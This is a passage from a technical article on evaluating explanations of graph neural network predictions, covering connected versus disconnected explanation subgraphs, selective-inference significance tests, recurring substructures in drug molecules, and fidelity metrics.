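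$$H(e_{ij}, e_{ik}) = -\bigl[(1 - e_{ij})\log(1 - e_{ik}) + e_{ij}\log e_{ik}\bigr]$$

The penalty is 0.33 if both weights are 0.9 or both are 0.1, but 2.08 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore favours keeping both neighbouring edges or dropping both. This discourages small fragments, because the penalty is high at the borders of a highlighted piece. It doesn't force larger pieces to join, and two at opposite ends of a molecule add no more to the penalty than two that are close together.

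Luo and colleagues left this penalty out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with other explainers fair. Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGExplainer to another type of GNN and also left the penalty out, because they found it unnecessary for their explanations.

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for connection in *GISExplainer*, calling disconnected explanations "counterintuitive and unfaithful". They argue that such explanations don't fit how molecules work, or how GNNs pass information along edges. Their explainer deals only with node classification. It starts at the target node and repeatedly adds the neighbouring edge that most increases the importance of the subgraph, stopping when the importance no longer rises. To measure importance, it takes groups of edges within the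 subgraph and compares the Shapley value of each group with the sum of its members' separate values. It counts both positive and negative differences, since edges may also work against each other.

The argument about message passing is sound for explanations that mark edges as routes. These should reach the target node, because whatever influences its prediction must travel along edges. But a node on a route may only pass on a message and contribute nothing of its own, like most nodes on the five-node path with a single signal, so an explanation that marks nodes as sources of evidence can have gaps. When the network classifies a whole graph, even the routes need not connect to each other.

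The fidelity results of Xian and colleagues are also mixed. On graphs with planted six-node rings, PGExplainer, which doesn't require a connected subgraph, had the highest fidelity (99.22 out of 100). GISExplainer can also stop too early because it adds one edge at a time, and Xian and colleagues list local optima among its disadvantages. If it used the node scores of our chain and started at e, it would add f and then have to cross three weak nodes to reach a.

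### When separate parts act together

A network may need two parts of a graph at once, and these parts may be far apart. To test this, Azzolin and colleagues built a data set of 1,000 random graphs with up to three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel) attached to each at random positions. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the shapes, and to class 0 otherwise.

The class depends on the combination of shapes. Suppose an explainer marks only the house in a graph that contains a house and a grid. It might mark the same house in a graph of the opposite class that contains no other shape. The reader would then have identical explanations for opposite predictions. To show both shapes in one connected subgraph, the explainer would have to include the random graph's nodes between them, which are irrelevant to the label.

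Azzolin and colleagues therefore allow several pieces. They chose PGExplainer because it can return disconnected patterns, applied a threshold, and treated every connected piece as a separate item. Their method, GLGExplainer, then groups similar pieces and learns logical rules about which combinations lead to which class. The rules gave the correct class for 98% of the test graphs. This is good evidence that the separate pieces contained the information needed to predict the class, at least for artificial shapes.

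SubgraphX and GISExplainer could easily miss such a combination because of their time-saving shortcuts. SubgraphX draws its random sets only from nodes close to the candidate subgraph (within three edges for a three-layer network) and sets the features of all other nodes to zero. If a prediction needs two groups of atoms that are further apart than this, the second group is always blank while SubgraphX scores the first. Adding the first group then changes nothing, so it scores about zero. This may be one reason why SubgraphX did so badly in the GraphXAI test on molecules that needed both fluorine and a carbonyl group. GISExplainer defines the joint effect of any disconnected group of edges as zero. Neither method can therefore provide evidence that distant parts don't act together.

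Real molecules raise the same issue. In a mutagenic molecule shown by Luo and colleagues, PGExplainer marks both nitro groups. A connected explanation could include both only by adding the atoms between them. In two mutagenic molecules that Yuan and colleagues take from a smaller collection, SubgraphX marks carbon rings. They count this as a success because chemists associate both rings and nitro groups with mutations. Luo and colleagues count it as a mistake when GNNExplainer marks rings, because rings are common in both classes. The two teams explained different networks, so each explanation could be faithful. But requiring a connected explanation is bound to favour a ring over two groups attached to it.

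In drug discovery, a pharmacophore is a set of chemical features at particular positions in space that together help a molecule bind to its target, such as a spot that can accept a hydrogen bond and a water-repelling ring some distance away. The features need not be next to each other in the molecule.

Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, used pharmacophores to test explainers. They collected molecules that chemists had tested against three proteins involved in breast cancer, CDK2, CDK4 and CDK6. They gave each molecule a new label, positive if it matched every feature of a pharmacophore to within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres). The pharmacophore had five features for CDK2 and three each for CDK4 and CDK6. They trained several models on these labels, including a GNN, which they explained with plain gradients and Grad-CAM.

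For the GNN, they highlighted the top five atoms and counted a feature as found if at least one of its atoms was among them. To find all five CDK2 features with five atoms, an explainer would usually have to mark one atom from each, so a perfect score could look just like the scattered map that worries our chemist.

Their second measure, PharmacoScore, does not require choosing a number of atoms. It is an AUC, like the one for the cancer genes, but it compares the scores of the pharmacophore's atoms with those of the rest of the molecule. Sułek and colleagues conclude that the explanations were inconsistent and did not identify the features that determined the label.

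In these results, requiring a connected explanation would often have ruled out the correct answer, but allowing separate pieces didn't lead the explainers to it. The networks may be part of the problem, since Sułek and colleagues found that common models, including the GNN, had trouble learning the pharmacophores at all. On the CDK2 labels, which were almost evenly split, the GNN was right for 72% of the test molecules. It received the atoms and bonds but not their positions in space, so it may have relied on other patterns that often occur in matching molecules. If so, a faithful explanation would show those patterns and get a low PharmacoScore.

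### Which version to report

If the network classifies nodes, a disconnected piece usually means that the score cutoff removed an intermediate node between that piece and the target. Restoring a short path to the target fixes this, and drawing the restored nodes in a paler colour lets readers tell the nodes that scored highly from those that only connect them. When several paths are equally short, as between opposite atoms of a six-membered ring, the choice of path is arbitrary, and readers should know that.

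For a prediction about a whole graph, it helps to calculate how much of the score is lost by requiring the subgraph to be connected. On the chain, the best connected set of three has 71% of the total score of the top three (1.80 out of 2.55). If a had scored only 0.2, the figure would have been 97%, and the connected set would have been easier to read while losing very little of the score. This comparison makes sense only for scores that add up to the output, such as those from integrated gradients or LRP. For other explainers, one can keep only one set at a time and compare the network's predictions.

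If the subgraph doesn't have to be connected, the main risk is that some marked nodes are noise. One warning sign is that the stray nodes change when someone reruns the explainer or moves the threshold slightly, while the larger pieces stay the same. Requiring a connected subgraph may leave out a cause or include filler, which shows up as low-scoring nodes inside the marked region. If a cause is missing, the prediction may collapse when only the connected piece is kept, or graphs in different classes may get identical explanations.

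Both versions are worth showing when requiring a connected subgraph lowers the score a lot and there is no independent reason to expect a single group. The chemist's case fits this description if the best connected fragment of three atoms scores far below the three stray atoms. The report on the molecule should then show the stray atoms and the best connected fragment side by side, with their scores.

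## Testing whether the highlighted nodes differ from noise

To judge whether three stray atoms are noise, the chemist needs to compare them with random highlighting. Suppose a program ignores the network and highlights a share $p$ of a graph's nodes at random. A highlighted node with $d$ neighbours is isolated if none of them are highlighted, which happens with probability of about $(1-p)^d$. The table applies this to a graph of 256 nodes in which the program highlights 26, or about a tenth.

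| Neighbours per node | Probability that a highlighted node is isolated | Expected number isolated, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1 |

On a sparse graph with three neighbours per node, nearly three quarters of random highlights are isolated. Correct highlights in different parts of the graph would be isolated too, so isolation is only weak evidence of noise. On a dense graph with 30 neighbours per node, each highlighted node has about three highlighted neighbours by chance, so finding connected highlights there is only weak evidence of a signal. A large connected group on a sparse graph, or many isolated nodes on a dense one, would be more informative because random highlighting rarely produces either.

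Molecules are sparse graphs, which is why three atoms picked at random in aspirin are so often all isolated.

The formula assumes that noise affects each node independently, which isn't true of every explainer. CAM scores nodes after message passing, which spreads noise to neighbours just as it spreads signal. In a long chain with independent noise at every node, two layers of plain averaging produce a correlation of 0.84 between the final values of adjacent nodes and 0.53 between those of nodes two edges apart. The highest-scoring nodes therefore tend to be next to each other, so a connected patch in a CAM map can be pure noise.

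A fairer baseline shuffles the features among the nodes, computes a new map with the same network and explainer, and counts the isolated highlights, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real map has about as many isolated highlights as the shuffled maps, the arrangement of its highlights is no reason to trust or distrust it.

### Choosing and testing nodes on the same data

If the features are measurements, such as voltages or gene activity, a more direct check is to test whether the highlighted nodes differ from the others by more than measurement noise would explain, as they should if the signal is real. However, a standard significance test can give very misleading results here.

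Take 256 nodes, each with one feature that is pure noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an explainer highlights the 26 nodes with the highest values, which average about 1.75. A naive test treats these nodes as if someone had picked them before seeing the data. The average of 26 such nodes has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.2$, so the test gives

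$$z = 1.75 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 9$$

The data contain no signal, yet the p-value (the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least this extreme) is below $10^{-18}$, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

Statisticians call this mistake double-dipping, because it uses the same data to choose the nodes and to test them. It does more harm the more closely the scores follow the features. The example is the worst case, because the explainer ranks the nodes by the same values that the test compares. By contrast, the plain gradient on the five-node path was the same for every input, so noise in the features could not affect which nodes it highlighted, and a naive test would be valid. CAM is somewhere between these two cases.

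The usual way to avoid double-dipping is to choose the nodes with one half of the data and test them with the other. In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out that this isn't possible for an importance map, because the map explains a single input. A second brain recording from the same person, for example, would have its own map.

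### How selective inference corrects for the choice

Nishino and colleagues instead correct the p-value for the way the explainer chose the nodes. They use selective inference, which statisticians first developed for linear models to test variables selected using the same data. They consider only data sets for which the explainer would have highlighted the same nodes, and work out how often noise would produce such a large difference in those data sets.

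Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-driven Salient Region*, had already developed a test of this kind for importance maps from deep learning models. Takeuchi, also one of Nishino's co-authors, illustrates it with scans of two patients. In both, the importance map highlights a region that might be a tumour. The selective p-value is 0.00 for the patient who has a tumour and 0.78 for the one who doesn't.

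For graphs, Nishino and colleagues assume that the measured features $X$ are the sum of an unknown true signal $\mu$ and normally distributed noise with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They make no assumption about the signal.

They then compute a CAM map and rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1. Nodes that score above 0.7 form the salient set $V^+$, and nodes that score 0.3 or less form the non-salient set $V^-$. The test leaves out the nodes in between.

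The null hypothesis is that the two sets have the same average signal:

$$\frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{v \in V^+}\sum_{i}\mu_{v,i} \;=\; \frac{1}{|V^-|}\sum_{u \in V^-}\sum_{j}\mu_{u,j}$$

where $\mu_{v,i}$ is the true value of feature $i$ at node $v$. The test statistic $T$ is the same difference computed from the measured features and divided by its standard deviation:

$$T = \frac{\eta^\top X}{\sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma\, \eta}}$$

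The vector $\eta$ gives a weight of $1/|V^+|$ to features of salient nodes, $-1/|V^-|$ to features of non-salient nodes, and 0 to the rest. The naive test assumes that $T$ follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, which would be true if the two sets had been fixed in advance.

The selective test conditions on the choice, which means that it counts only inputs that lead to the same two sets. In principle one would have to search all possible inputs, and a graph with 256 nodes and five features per node has 1,280 numbers that could vary. Nishino and colleagues reduce this to a single number by also holding fixed every part of the data that is statistically independent of $T$. What remains is a straight line of possible inputs,

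$$X(z) = a + bz$$

where $z$ is the value of $T$, and $a$ and $b$ follow from the data and the noise covariance. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all values of $z$ for which CAM selects the same salient and non-salient nodes as in the real data. The selective p-value is then

$$p = P\bigl(|T| > |T_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; T \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr)$$

where $T$ follows a standard normal distribution cut down to $\mathcal{Z}$, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the value in the real data.

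The program finds $\mathcal{Z}$ by using the fact that a network built from linear steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear. As $z$ changes, each node's CAM score follows a straight line until some ReLU switches on or off, then follows another. Within one piece, solving a linear equation for each node shows where the scores cross a threshold. The program goes through the values of $z$ piece by piece and keeps the stretches where the two sets match the real ones. $\mathcal{Z}$ may consist of several separate stretches.

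### The test on the five-node path

Suppose the features of the five-node path are measurements with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the measured values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The rescaled CAM scores are 0, 0.33, 1, 0.33, 0. Node 3 is therefore salient, nodes 1 and 5 are non-salient, and the test leaves out nodes 2 and 4.

The value at node 3 is 1 higher than the average of nodes 1 and 5. The standard deviation of this difference is $0.3\sqrt{1 + 1/2} \approx 0.37$, so $T = 2.72$, and the naive p-value is 0.006.

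For the selective p-value, let the difference take some other value $u$ while the rest of the data stays the same. The values of nodes 2 and 4 don't change, and neither does the sum of the other three or the gap between nodes 1 and 5. The features become

$$\frac{1-u}{3},\quad 0,\quad \frac{1+2u}{3},\quad 0,\quad \frac{1-u}{3}$$

which gives back the measured values when $u = 1$. Putting these features through the network shows that CAM selects the same two sets only if $u$ is greater than 0.82. Just below that, the rescaled scores of nodes 2 and 4 drop to 0.3 or less and they join the non-salient set. In units of $T$, the limit is 2.23. Noise exceeds 2.72 in about a quarter of the cases in which it exceeds 2.23, so the selective p-value is 0.25.

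The difference that looked highly significant could easily be noise once we account for CAM having picked the nodes. A stronger signal would still pass the test. For example, if the measured value at node 3 were 2, the selective p-value would be 0.006.

The selective p-value also depends on the thresholds, even when they don't change which nodes are selected. With a lower threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.3, CAM still selects the same two sets on the path. But the range of $u$ that leads to this selection widens to everything above 0.54, and the selective p-value falls from 0.25 to 0.045. The test is valid with either threshold if the researcher fixes it before looking at the data. Trying several thresholds and reporting the lowest p-value would be another form of double-dipping.

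### Results on graphs of pure noise

A valid test at the 5% level should report a signal in 5% of graphs that contain only noise. Nishino and colleagues prove that their test achieves exactly this rate, even on small graphs, if the assumptions about the noise hold. The proof makes no assumption about how the network was trained.

They also checked the error rate by simulation, using a GNN with three graph convolution layers. For each setting they generated 1,000 random graphs with an average of three neighbours per node. The graphs had 32 to 256 nodes, with five to 20 features per node. The noise was independent in half of the settings and slightly correlated between nearby nodes and between features in the other half.

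The selective test kept the error rate at about 5% throughout, while the naive test's rate was higher. A third method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the naive p-value by the number of possible choices. Each node can be salient, non-salient or neither, so $n$ nodes allow $3^n$ choices. For 256 nodes this is about $10^{122}$, so a result would need a $z$ of nearly 24 to count as significant. The Bonferroni correction therefore produced almost no false positives but missed many real signals.

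To measure how often the tests found a real signal, Nishino and colleagues raised each feature value with a probability of 10%, by between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. The selective test found the signal more often than both the Bonferroni method and a simpler version of itself that left out the search for further stretches of $\mathcal{Z}$. The simpler version also controls false positives, but it takes less of the data into account.

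In this design, about 41% of the nodes had at least one raised value among their five features, and these nodes were scattered at random over the graph. The test can therefore detect a signal that doesn't form a connected group. Although the paper calls the salient nodes a "salient subgraph", the test statistic doesn't depend on whether they are connected to each other.

Real noise is rarely exactly normal, and its covariance is usually unknown. In further simulations, the error rate stayed close to the intended level for five other families of noise distributions that deviated moderately from normal. It also stayed close when the researchers estimated the variance from the same data.

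### Results on brain recordings

Nishino and colleagues then applied the test to electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. They used a public data set in which 55 participants looked for particular targets in a rapid stream of images. A target usually triggers a positive voltage shift called the P300, while other images cause little or no shift. Each participant contributed 40 one-second recordings that followed a target (positive recordings) and 560 that followed another image (negative recordings).

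The researchers left out four sensors near the eyes and used the other 28. They cut each sensor's recording into ten segments of a tenth of a second. Each segment is a node with five voltage values, so the graph has 280 nodes. Edges join consecutive segments from the same sensor and simultaneous segments from adjacent sensors. An explanation of such a graph can easily consist of several disconnected pieces, for instance if the same part of the scalp matters at two separate moments.

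They trained the GNN on 15 participants. From each of the other 40, they used 520 negative recordings to estimate the noise covariance and kept the remaining 80 recordings (40 positive and 40 negative) for testing.

With the selective test, p-values tended to be small for positive recordings and large for negative ones, as they should be. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the figure captions are correct.) The naive test often gave small p-values for negative recordings too, which would have led a researcher to report a brain response where there was none.

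The paper illustrates this with individual recordings, so it is hard to judge how often the test would be wrong on real EEG. To estimate error rates, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial recordings per setting with the average signal and noise covariance of the real ones. The test kept false positives at the intended level and detected the signal more than 5% of the time, which is a minimum requirement for a useful test.

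### What a small p-value leaves open

This test assumes that the features contain measurement noise, so the chemist can't use it on the toxic molecule. An atom's features, such as its element and number of hydrogens, don't vary from one measurement to the next. An importance map of a molecule can still be unreliable, for example because the network learned a coincidence in its training data, but this test wouldn't detect that. The test suits brain recordings, gene activity and sensor networks much better.

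Nishino and colleagues tested the method only with CAM on a simple network, but it should work for any explainer whose scores are piecewise linear in the features. That should include gradient times input on a ReLU network. GNNExplainer would be much harder to handle because it finds its mask through many steps of gradient descent. The researchers rule out applying the method directly to graph transformers, and they can only approximate networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Larger networks and graphs also divide the line into more pieces, so the search takes longer.

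The test compares the nodes' features but doesn't check whether the network used them. Suppose the voltage rises at two groups of sensors whenever a target appears. The network relies on only one group, but a poor explainer highlights the other. The p-value may well be small because the highlighted voltages did rise, even though the explanation is wrong about the network.

The test can also miss a real difference. The statistic adds up all the features of a node, so if a segment's voltage rises and then falls by the same amount, the two changes cancel out. The test would then show no difference, though the network may have detected this pattern. The test is also of no use if all nodes have the same features and the label depends only on how they are connected.

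Finally, the p-value applies to the salient set as a whole. If a map highlights a connected group of 20 nodes and six isolated ones, the group could produce a small p-value by itself, even if the isolated nodes were noise. One could test the isolated nodes separately, since the method allows other weights $\eta$ as long as the statistic remains linear in the features. Testing each node individually would require a correction for the number of tests, because 26 tests of pure noise at the 5% level would produce 1.3 false positives on average.

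In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues test the network's output instead of the features. They create many variants of a graph by randomly adding and removing edges, preserving properties such as its connectivity. For each edge in the explanation, they measure how strongly the network supports its original prediction on variants with that edge and on variants without it. They then pool the two sets of results and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of equal size. The edge's p-value is the share of splits in which the random groups differ by at least as much as the original two sets. They remove edges with a p-value of 0.1 or more from the explanation.

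In one mutagenic molecule, removing a carbon–carbon bond had a sizeable effect on the prediction (0.35), but the average effect across the variants was only 0.03 (p = 0.5). Yu and colleagues therefore removed the bond from the explanation and kept the two nitro groups, which fits what chemists know about mutagenic molecules.

This test works for molecules because the randomness comes from the variants, not the features. But a threshold of 0.1 for each edge is lenient, since about three of every 30 edges with no effect would pass. Double-dipping may also return, because a search has already selected the edges by their effect on such variants. And a researcher can generate enough variants to make even a tiny effect significant, so the size of the effect matters as much as the p-value.

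### Patterns that recur across many graphs

Another way to separate signal from noise is to explain many graphs and look for highlights that recur. These are more likely to reflect a pattern that the network relies on, because random errors should differ from one graph to the next.

Pope and colleagues used Grad-CAM to look for such patterns in their scene graphs and molecules. They highlighted every node with a score above zero, split the highlights into connected pieces, and counted how often each kind of piece occurred. Raw counts would favour structures that are common anyway, such as carbon rings, so the accompanying *Supplementary* defines three ratios for each substructure $s$:

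$$R_e^s = \frac{N_e^s}{N_p^s + N_n^s}, \qquad R_p^s = \frac{N_p^s}{N_p^s + N_n^s}, \qquad R_n^s = \frac{N_n^s}{N_p^s + N_n^s}$$

Here $N_e^s$ is the number of times the substructure appears as a highlighted piece, and $N_p^s$ and $N_n^s$ are the numbers of times it occurs in graphs with positive and negative labels. Suppose a group of atoms occurs 150 times in toxic molecules and 50 times in harmless ones, and the explainer highlights it 120 times. Then $R_e = 0.6$ and $R_p = 0.75$, so the explainer highlights 60% of the group's occurrences, and 75% of its occurrences are in toxic molecules.

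The substructures with the highest $R_e$ made sense. In the scene graphs, they were a shelf with toiletries for "indoor", blue sky with clouds for "outdoor", and a pole with traffic lights for "urban". In the molecules, groups of three halogen atoms stood out for entry into the brain, amides for blocking β-secretase, and aromatic rings for activating the oestrogen receptor.

However, this analysis can't help with the chemist's stray atoms, because it counts only pieces with more than one node. Even if an explainer highlighted the same kind of isolated atom in every toxic molecule, that atom would not appear in the results.

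The ratios also don't account for how often random highlights would cover a substructure, only for how common the substructure is. Shuffling the scores within each graph and repeating the count would provide this chance baseline.

Ranking many substructures and reporting only the top few is also a form of selection. A substructure that occurs only once has $R_e = 1$ if the explainer happens to highlight it, so Pope and colleagues left out those that occurred ten times or fewer. This helps but may not be enough. Suppose 2,000 substructures occur 11 times each, and chance alone highlights each occurrence with probability 0.25. Two or three of them would then be highlighted at least eight times out of 11, and would probably top the list. A researcher can avoid this by finding the top substructures in one half of the graphs and counting them again in the other half. Splitting the data works here,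 but not for a single map, because the claim is about the whole collection of graphs.

### Recurring substructures in drug molecules

Weber, Morrone and colleagues (2021), in *Simplified, interpretable graph convolutional neural networks for small molecule activity prediction*, searched for recurring substructures on a larger scale. They trained GNNs to predict whether a molecule is active against each of 788 proteins, using the oldest 80% of each protein's data for training and the newest 20% for testing. They then explained the predictions for about 100 proteins that had more than 500 molecules and a fairly accurate GNN (AUC above 0.80).

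For each molecule, one study took the five atoms that scored highest in the network's last layer before the readout, along with everything within three bonds of each. A clustering program then grouped similar neighbourhoods from different molecules. This method can count an isolated atom because the atom's surroundings identify it. But it also turns every selected atom into a connected substructure, so the result isn't evidence that the network relied on a connected group.

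Several recurring substructures matched what medicinal chemists had found in the laboratory. For the β₂-adrenergic receptor, a target of asthma drugs, most highlights were on a particular double ring at one end of the molecule or on the chain next to it. Chemists had found that replacing this double ring removed much of a molecule's activity. For an enzyme of the hepatitis C virus, the highlights often included a carboxylic acid group on an aromatic ring. Two independent research teams had concluded that replacing this group would make the molecule much less active.

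The match was less complete for MMP-3, an enzyme with a zinc atom at its centre. Highlights on sulfonyl groups dominated all three clusters that the paper shows. But in one series of molecules, the explainer consistently did not highlight the hydroxamic acid, a group that chemists commonly use to bind the zinc. It may still have explained the network correctly. If nearly all the training molecules had a zinc-binding group, the presence of one would not help the network tell active molecules from inactive ones.

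The evidence from these successes is limited. A neighbourhood extending three bonds from an atom covers much of a small molecule. In aspirin, the one around the carboxyl carbon contains nine of the 13 non-hydrogen atoms. Five such neighbourhoods could easily include a known functional group by chance, and Weber and colleagues don't compare their results with random highlights. They also looked only at active molecules that the network had classified correctly, and some of their clusters were not very coherent. The laboratory results show what matters to the protein, so agreement with them is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

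A recurring pattern may also rest on fewer independent observations than it seems, because chemists tend to develop drugs in series of closely related molecules. If an explainer highlights the same group in 40 variants of one molecule, this is closer to one observation than to 40. Such series appear in Weber and colleagues' data, where the average similarity of a test molecule to its closest relative, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 within the test set but only 0.53 in the training set.

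Recurrence rules out random errors but not systematic ones. An explainer that favours atoms with many bonds will do so in every molecule. A network that has learned a coincidence, like the irrelevant carbonyl carbon that McCloskey and colleagues found, will rely on it every time. Weber and colleagues expect that some of their substructures reflect spurious connections in the data.

Even so, recurrence is the most practical noise check for the chemist's molecule. Suppose one of the three stray atoms is a chlorine on an aromatic ring. The chemist could run the explainer on 40 other molecules, preferably from different series, that the network labels toxic and that each have one such chlorine. If each molecule has about 20 atoms and the explainer always marks three, the chlorine would be marked by chance in about six of the 40. Eight would be little evidence against noise, but 25 would be far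 more than expected by chance. The count should exclude the original molecule, because the chemist chose the chlorine after seeing it marked there.

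## Checking that the highlighted nodes are the ones the model used

A chlorine that the explainer marks in 25 of 40 toxic molecules is probably more than noise, but the network may not be using it. The chemist can test whether the network relies on the marked atoms by changing them and running the network again.

### Removing the highlighted part or keeping only that part

Most fidelity scores come from one of two tests. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation subgraph. The removal test runs the network on the rest of the graph, and the keep test runs it on the explanation alone:

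$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(S)$$

A high $\text{Fid}_+$ means the predicted probability drops sharply when the highlighted part is removed. A $\text{Fid}_-$ near zero means the highlighted part is enough to preserve the prediction. Researchers usually average both over many graphs. Some measure the change in accuracy instead of probability, as Pope and colleagues did when they hid the highlighted nodes in graphs of scenes and molecules.

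Zheng, Shirani and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that neither test accounts for the size of the explanation. An explainer that highlights the whole graph gets the best possible score on both, so the scores are comparable only between explanations of the same size.

The two tests can also disagree about a small explanation. Suppose a molecule contains two groups of atoms, A and B. One network predicts "toxic" with probability 1 if either group is present, and another only if both are. Otherwise the probability is 0.

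| Highlighted part | Either is enough: $\text{Fid}_+$ | Either is enough: $\text{Fid}_-$ | Both needed: $\text{Fid}_+$ | Both needed: $\text{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other atoms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If either group A or group B is enough for the prediction, removing A changes nothing because B is still there, so the removal test gives A the same score as irrelevant atoms. The same happens with the compound with three toxic groups. A scores well on the keep test because A alone preserves the prediction.

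If the network needs both groups, the removal test finds A but the keep test misses it, because keeping A alone is no better than keeping irrelevant atoms.

### Why isolated nodes are the hardest to test

Both tests assume that the network still works properly on a graph with parts missing, but cutting a node's edges also changes how the network processes that node. The carboxyl carbon of aspirin has three neighbours, so in a graph convolution its own features enter each layer with a weight of 1/4. If the keep test cuts all three bonds, this weight rises to 1 and no neighbour's features enter. The classifier may then receive inputs unlike any in its training, and its answer may have little to do with whether the atom mattered.

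A connected explanation is affected less because it keeps its internal edges. If the chemist keeps the whole carboxyl group, the carbon loses only its bond to the ring. Its self-weight rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the two oxygens' self-weights don't change.

The result also depends on how a program removes the other nodes. On the five-node path, where node 3 produced the whole output of 0.222, a program can keep only node 3 in at least three ways.

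| What the program does | Output | $\text{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the other four nodes | 1 | −0.778 |
| Keeps all five nodes but cuts every edge | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Keeps the graph and sets the other features to zero | 0.222 | 0 |

The first output is much too high because the readout averages over one node instead of five. The third is exactly right here, but only because the other features were already zero. In a molecule, an atom whose features are all zero has no element, and the network wasn't trained on such atoms either.

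Removal has a similar problem. If a program cuts the two edges at node 3 but leaves the node in place, the output falls only from 0.222 to 0.2, although node 3 is the sole cause. Zheng and colleagues define both tests in terms of edges, and an explanation made up of isolated nodes contains no edges. Removing it therefore leaves the graph unchanged, and $\text{Fid}_+$ is zero whether or not the explanation is correct.

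Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, measured how much cutting out a subgraph can distort the keep test. They attached a house, cycle or crane shape to each of 3,000 random trees and trained a GNN to identify the shape. The network gave the right answer an average probability of 0.958 on full graphs but only 0.438 on the shape alone, although the shape determines the label. In one graph, it gave the right answer a probability of 0.21 on the house alone and 0.70 on a less informative piece. The network classified many different pieces as "cycle", so the test barely separated good explanations from bad ones.

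Their example from a set of film reviews is closer to the chemist's problem. The graph is a sentence with words as nodes, and the network classified it as negative. The explanation highlighted "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny", which makes sense to a reader. Yet the network gave "negative" a probability of only 0.385 from these fragments alone. Wu and colleagues suspect the probability was low because the fragments were disconnected or too sparse.

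### Repairing the tests

To address this, Wu and colleagues turn the cut-out piece back into something like a normal graph before testing it. They train a second model to generate plausible completions, draw 50, and estimate the explanation's effect from the network's predictions on them. This raised the score of the review fragments from 0.385 to 0.913. In the data with attached shapes, it also ranked six explainers in an order close to their ranking by overlap with the true shape (rank correlation 0.943, versus 0.011 for the plain keep test).

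But the completions for the true shapes still scored only 0.603 on average, compared with 0.958 for full graphs. The generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation, so it may join isolated highlights that are far apart in the real graph. Because the generator takes the full graph as input and its training emphasises differences between classes, some of the improvement may come from the generator instead of the highlighted nodes.

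Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, adapt the network to the damaged graphs instead. They remove the top-ranked 10% of edges from every graph, continue training the network on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score for removing a fraction $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after removing } t \text{ and retraining}$$

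A high score means that the removed edges carried information that the network could not recover from the rest of the graph.

They first checked the method on synthetic graphs with an attached house or grid. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first, so the drop came from the removal itself. With retraining, removing irrelevant edges didn't affect accuracy, but removing the edges of the house or grid caused a sharp drop once 10% of all edges were gone.

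Amara and colleagues then compared explainers on six data sets. They report that Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and PGExplainer, among others, were no better than choosing edges at random. GNNExplainer did better, roughly matching both the random choice and the true pattern. But in every data set with a known pattern except one (molecules with benzene rings), removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the true pattern. On those data sets, scoring no better than random is therefore weak evidence against an explainer. On the MUTAG molecules, the network was still 85% accurate after half the edges were removed at random, so many edges were probably redundant.

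Retraining also changes the network whose prediction needs explaining. Suppose the original network relied only on group A, and group B predicts toxicity equally well. Once A is removed, the retrained network can learn to use B without losing accuracy. GInX-Eval would then score A as uninformative even though the original network depended on it.

Zheng and colleagues avoid retraining by damaging the graph less. Their removal test deletes each highlighted edge with a probability of only 10%. Their keep test preserves the explanation and each other edge with a probability of 90%. If $E_\alpha$ picks each edge with probability $\alpha$, the new scores are

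$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\bigr], \qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(G) - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\bigr]$$

with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives back the original tests.

To check these scores, the researchers deleted some edges from each graph's true pattern, added irrelevant ones, and measured how far each altered copy was from the original. As this distance grows, the removal score should fall and the keep score should rise, so their ideal rank correlations with distance are −1 and 1, respectively. The results for a graph convolutional network were as follows:

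| Data set | Removal, original | Removal, robust | Keep, original | Keep, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with rings | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Trees with grids | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Random graphs with one of two patterns | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Mutagenic molecules | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |

The original tests failed on three of the four data sets, and the robust ones succeeded on all four. But with another type of network (a graph isomorphism network), both versions ranked the trees with grids almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalised poorly on the task.

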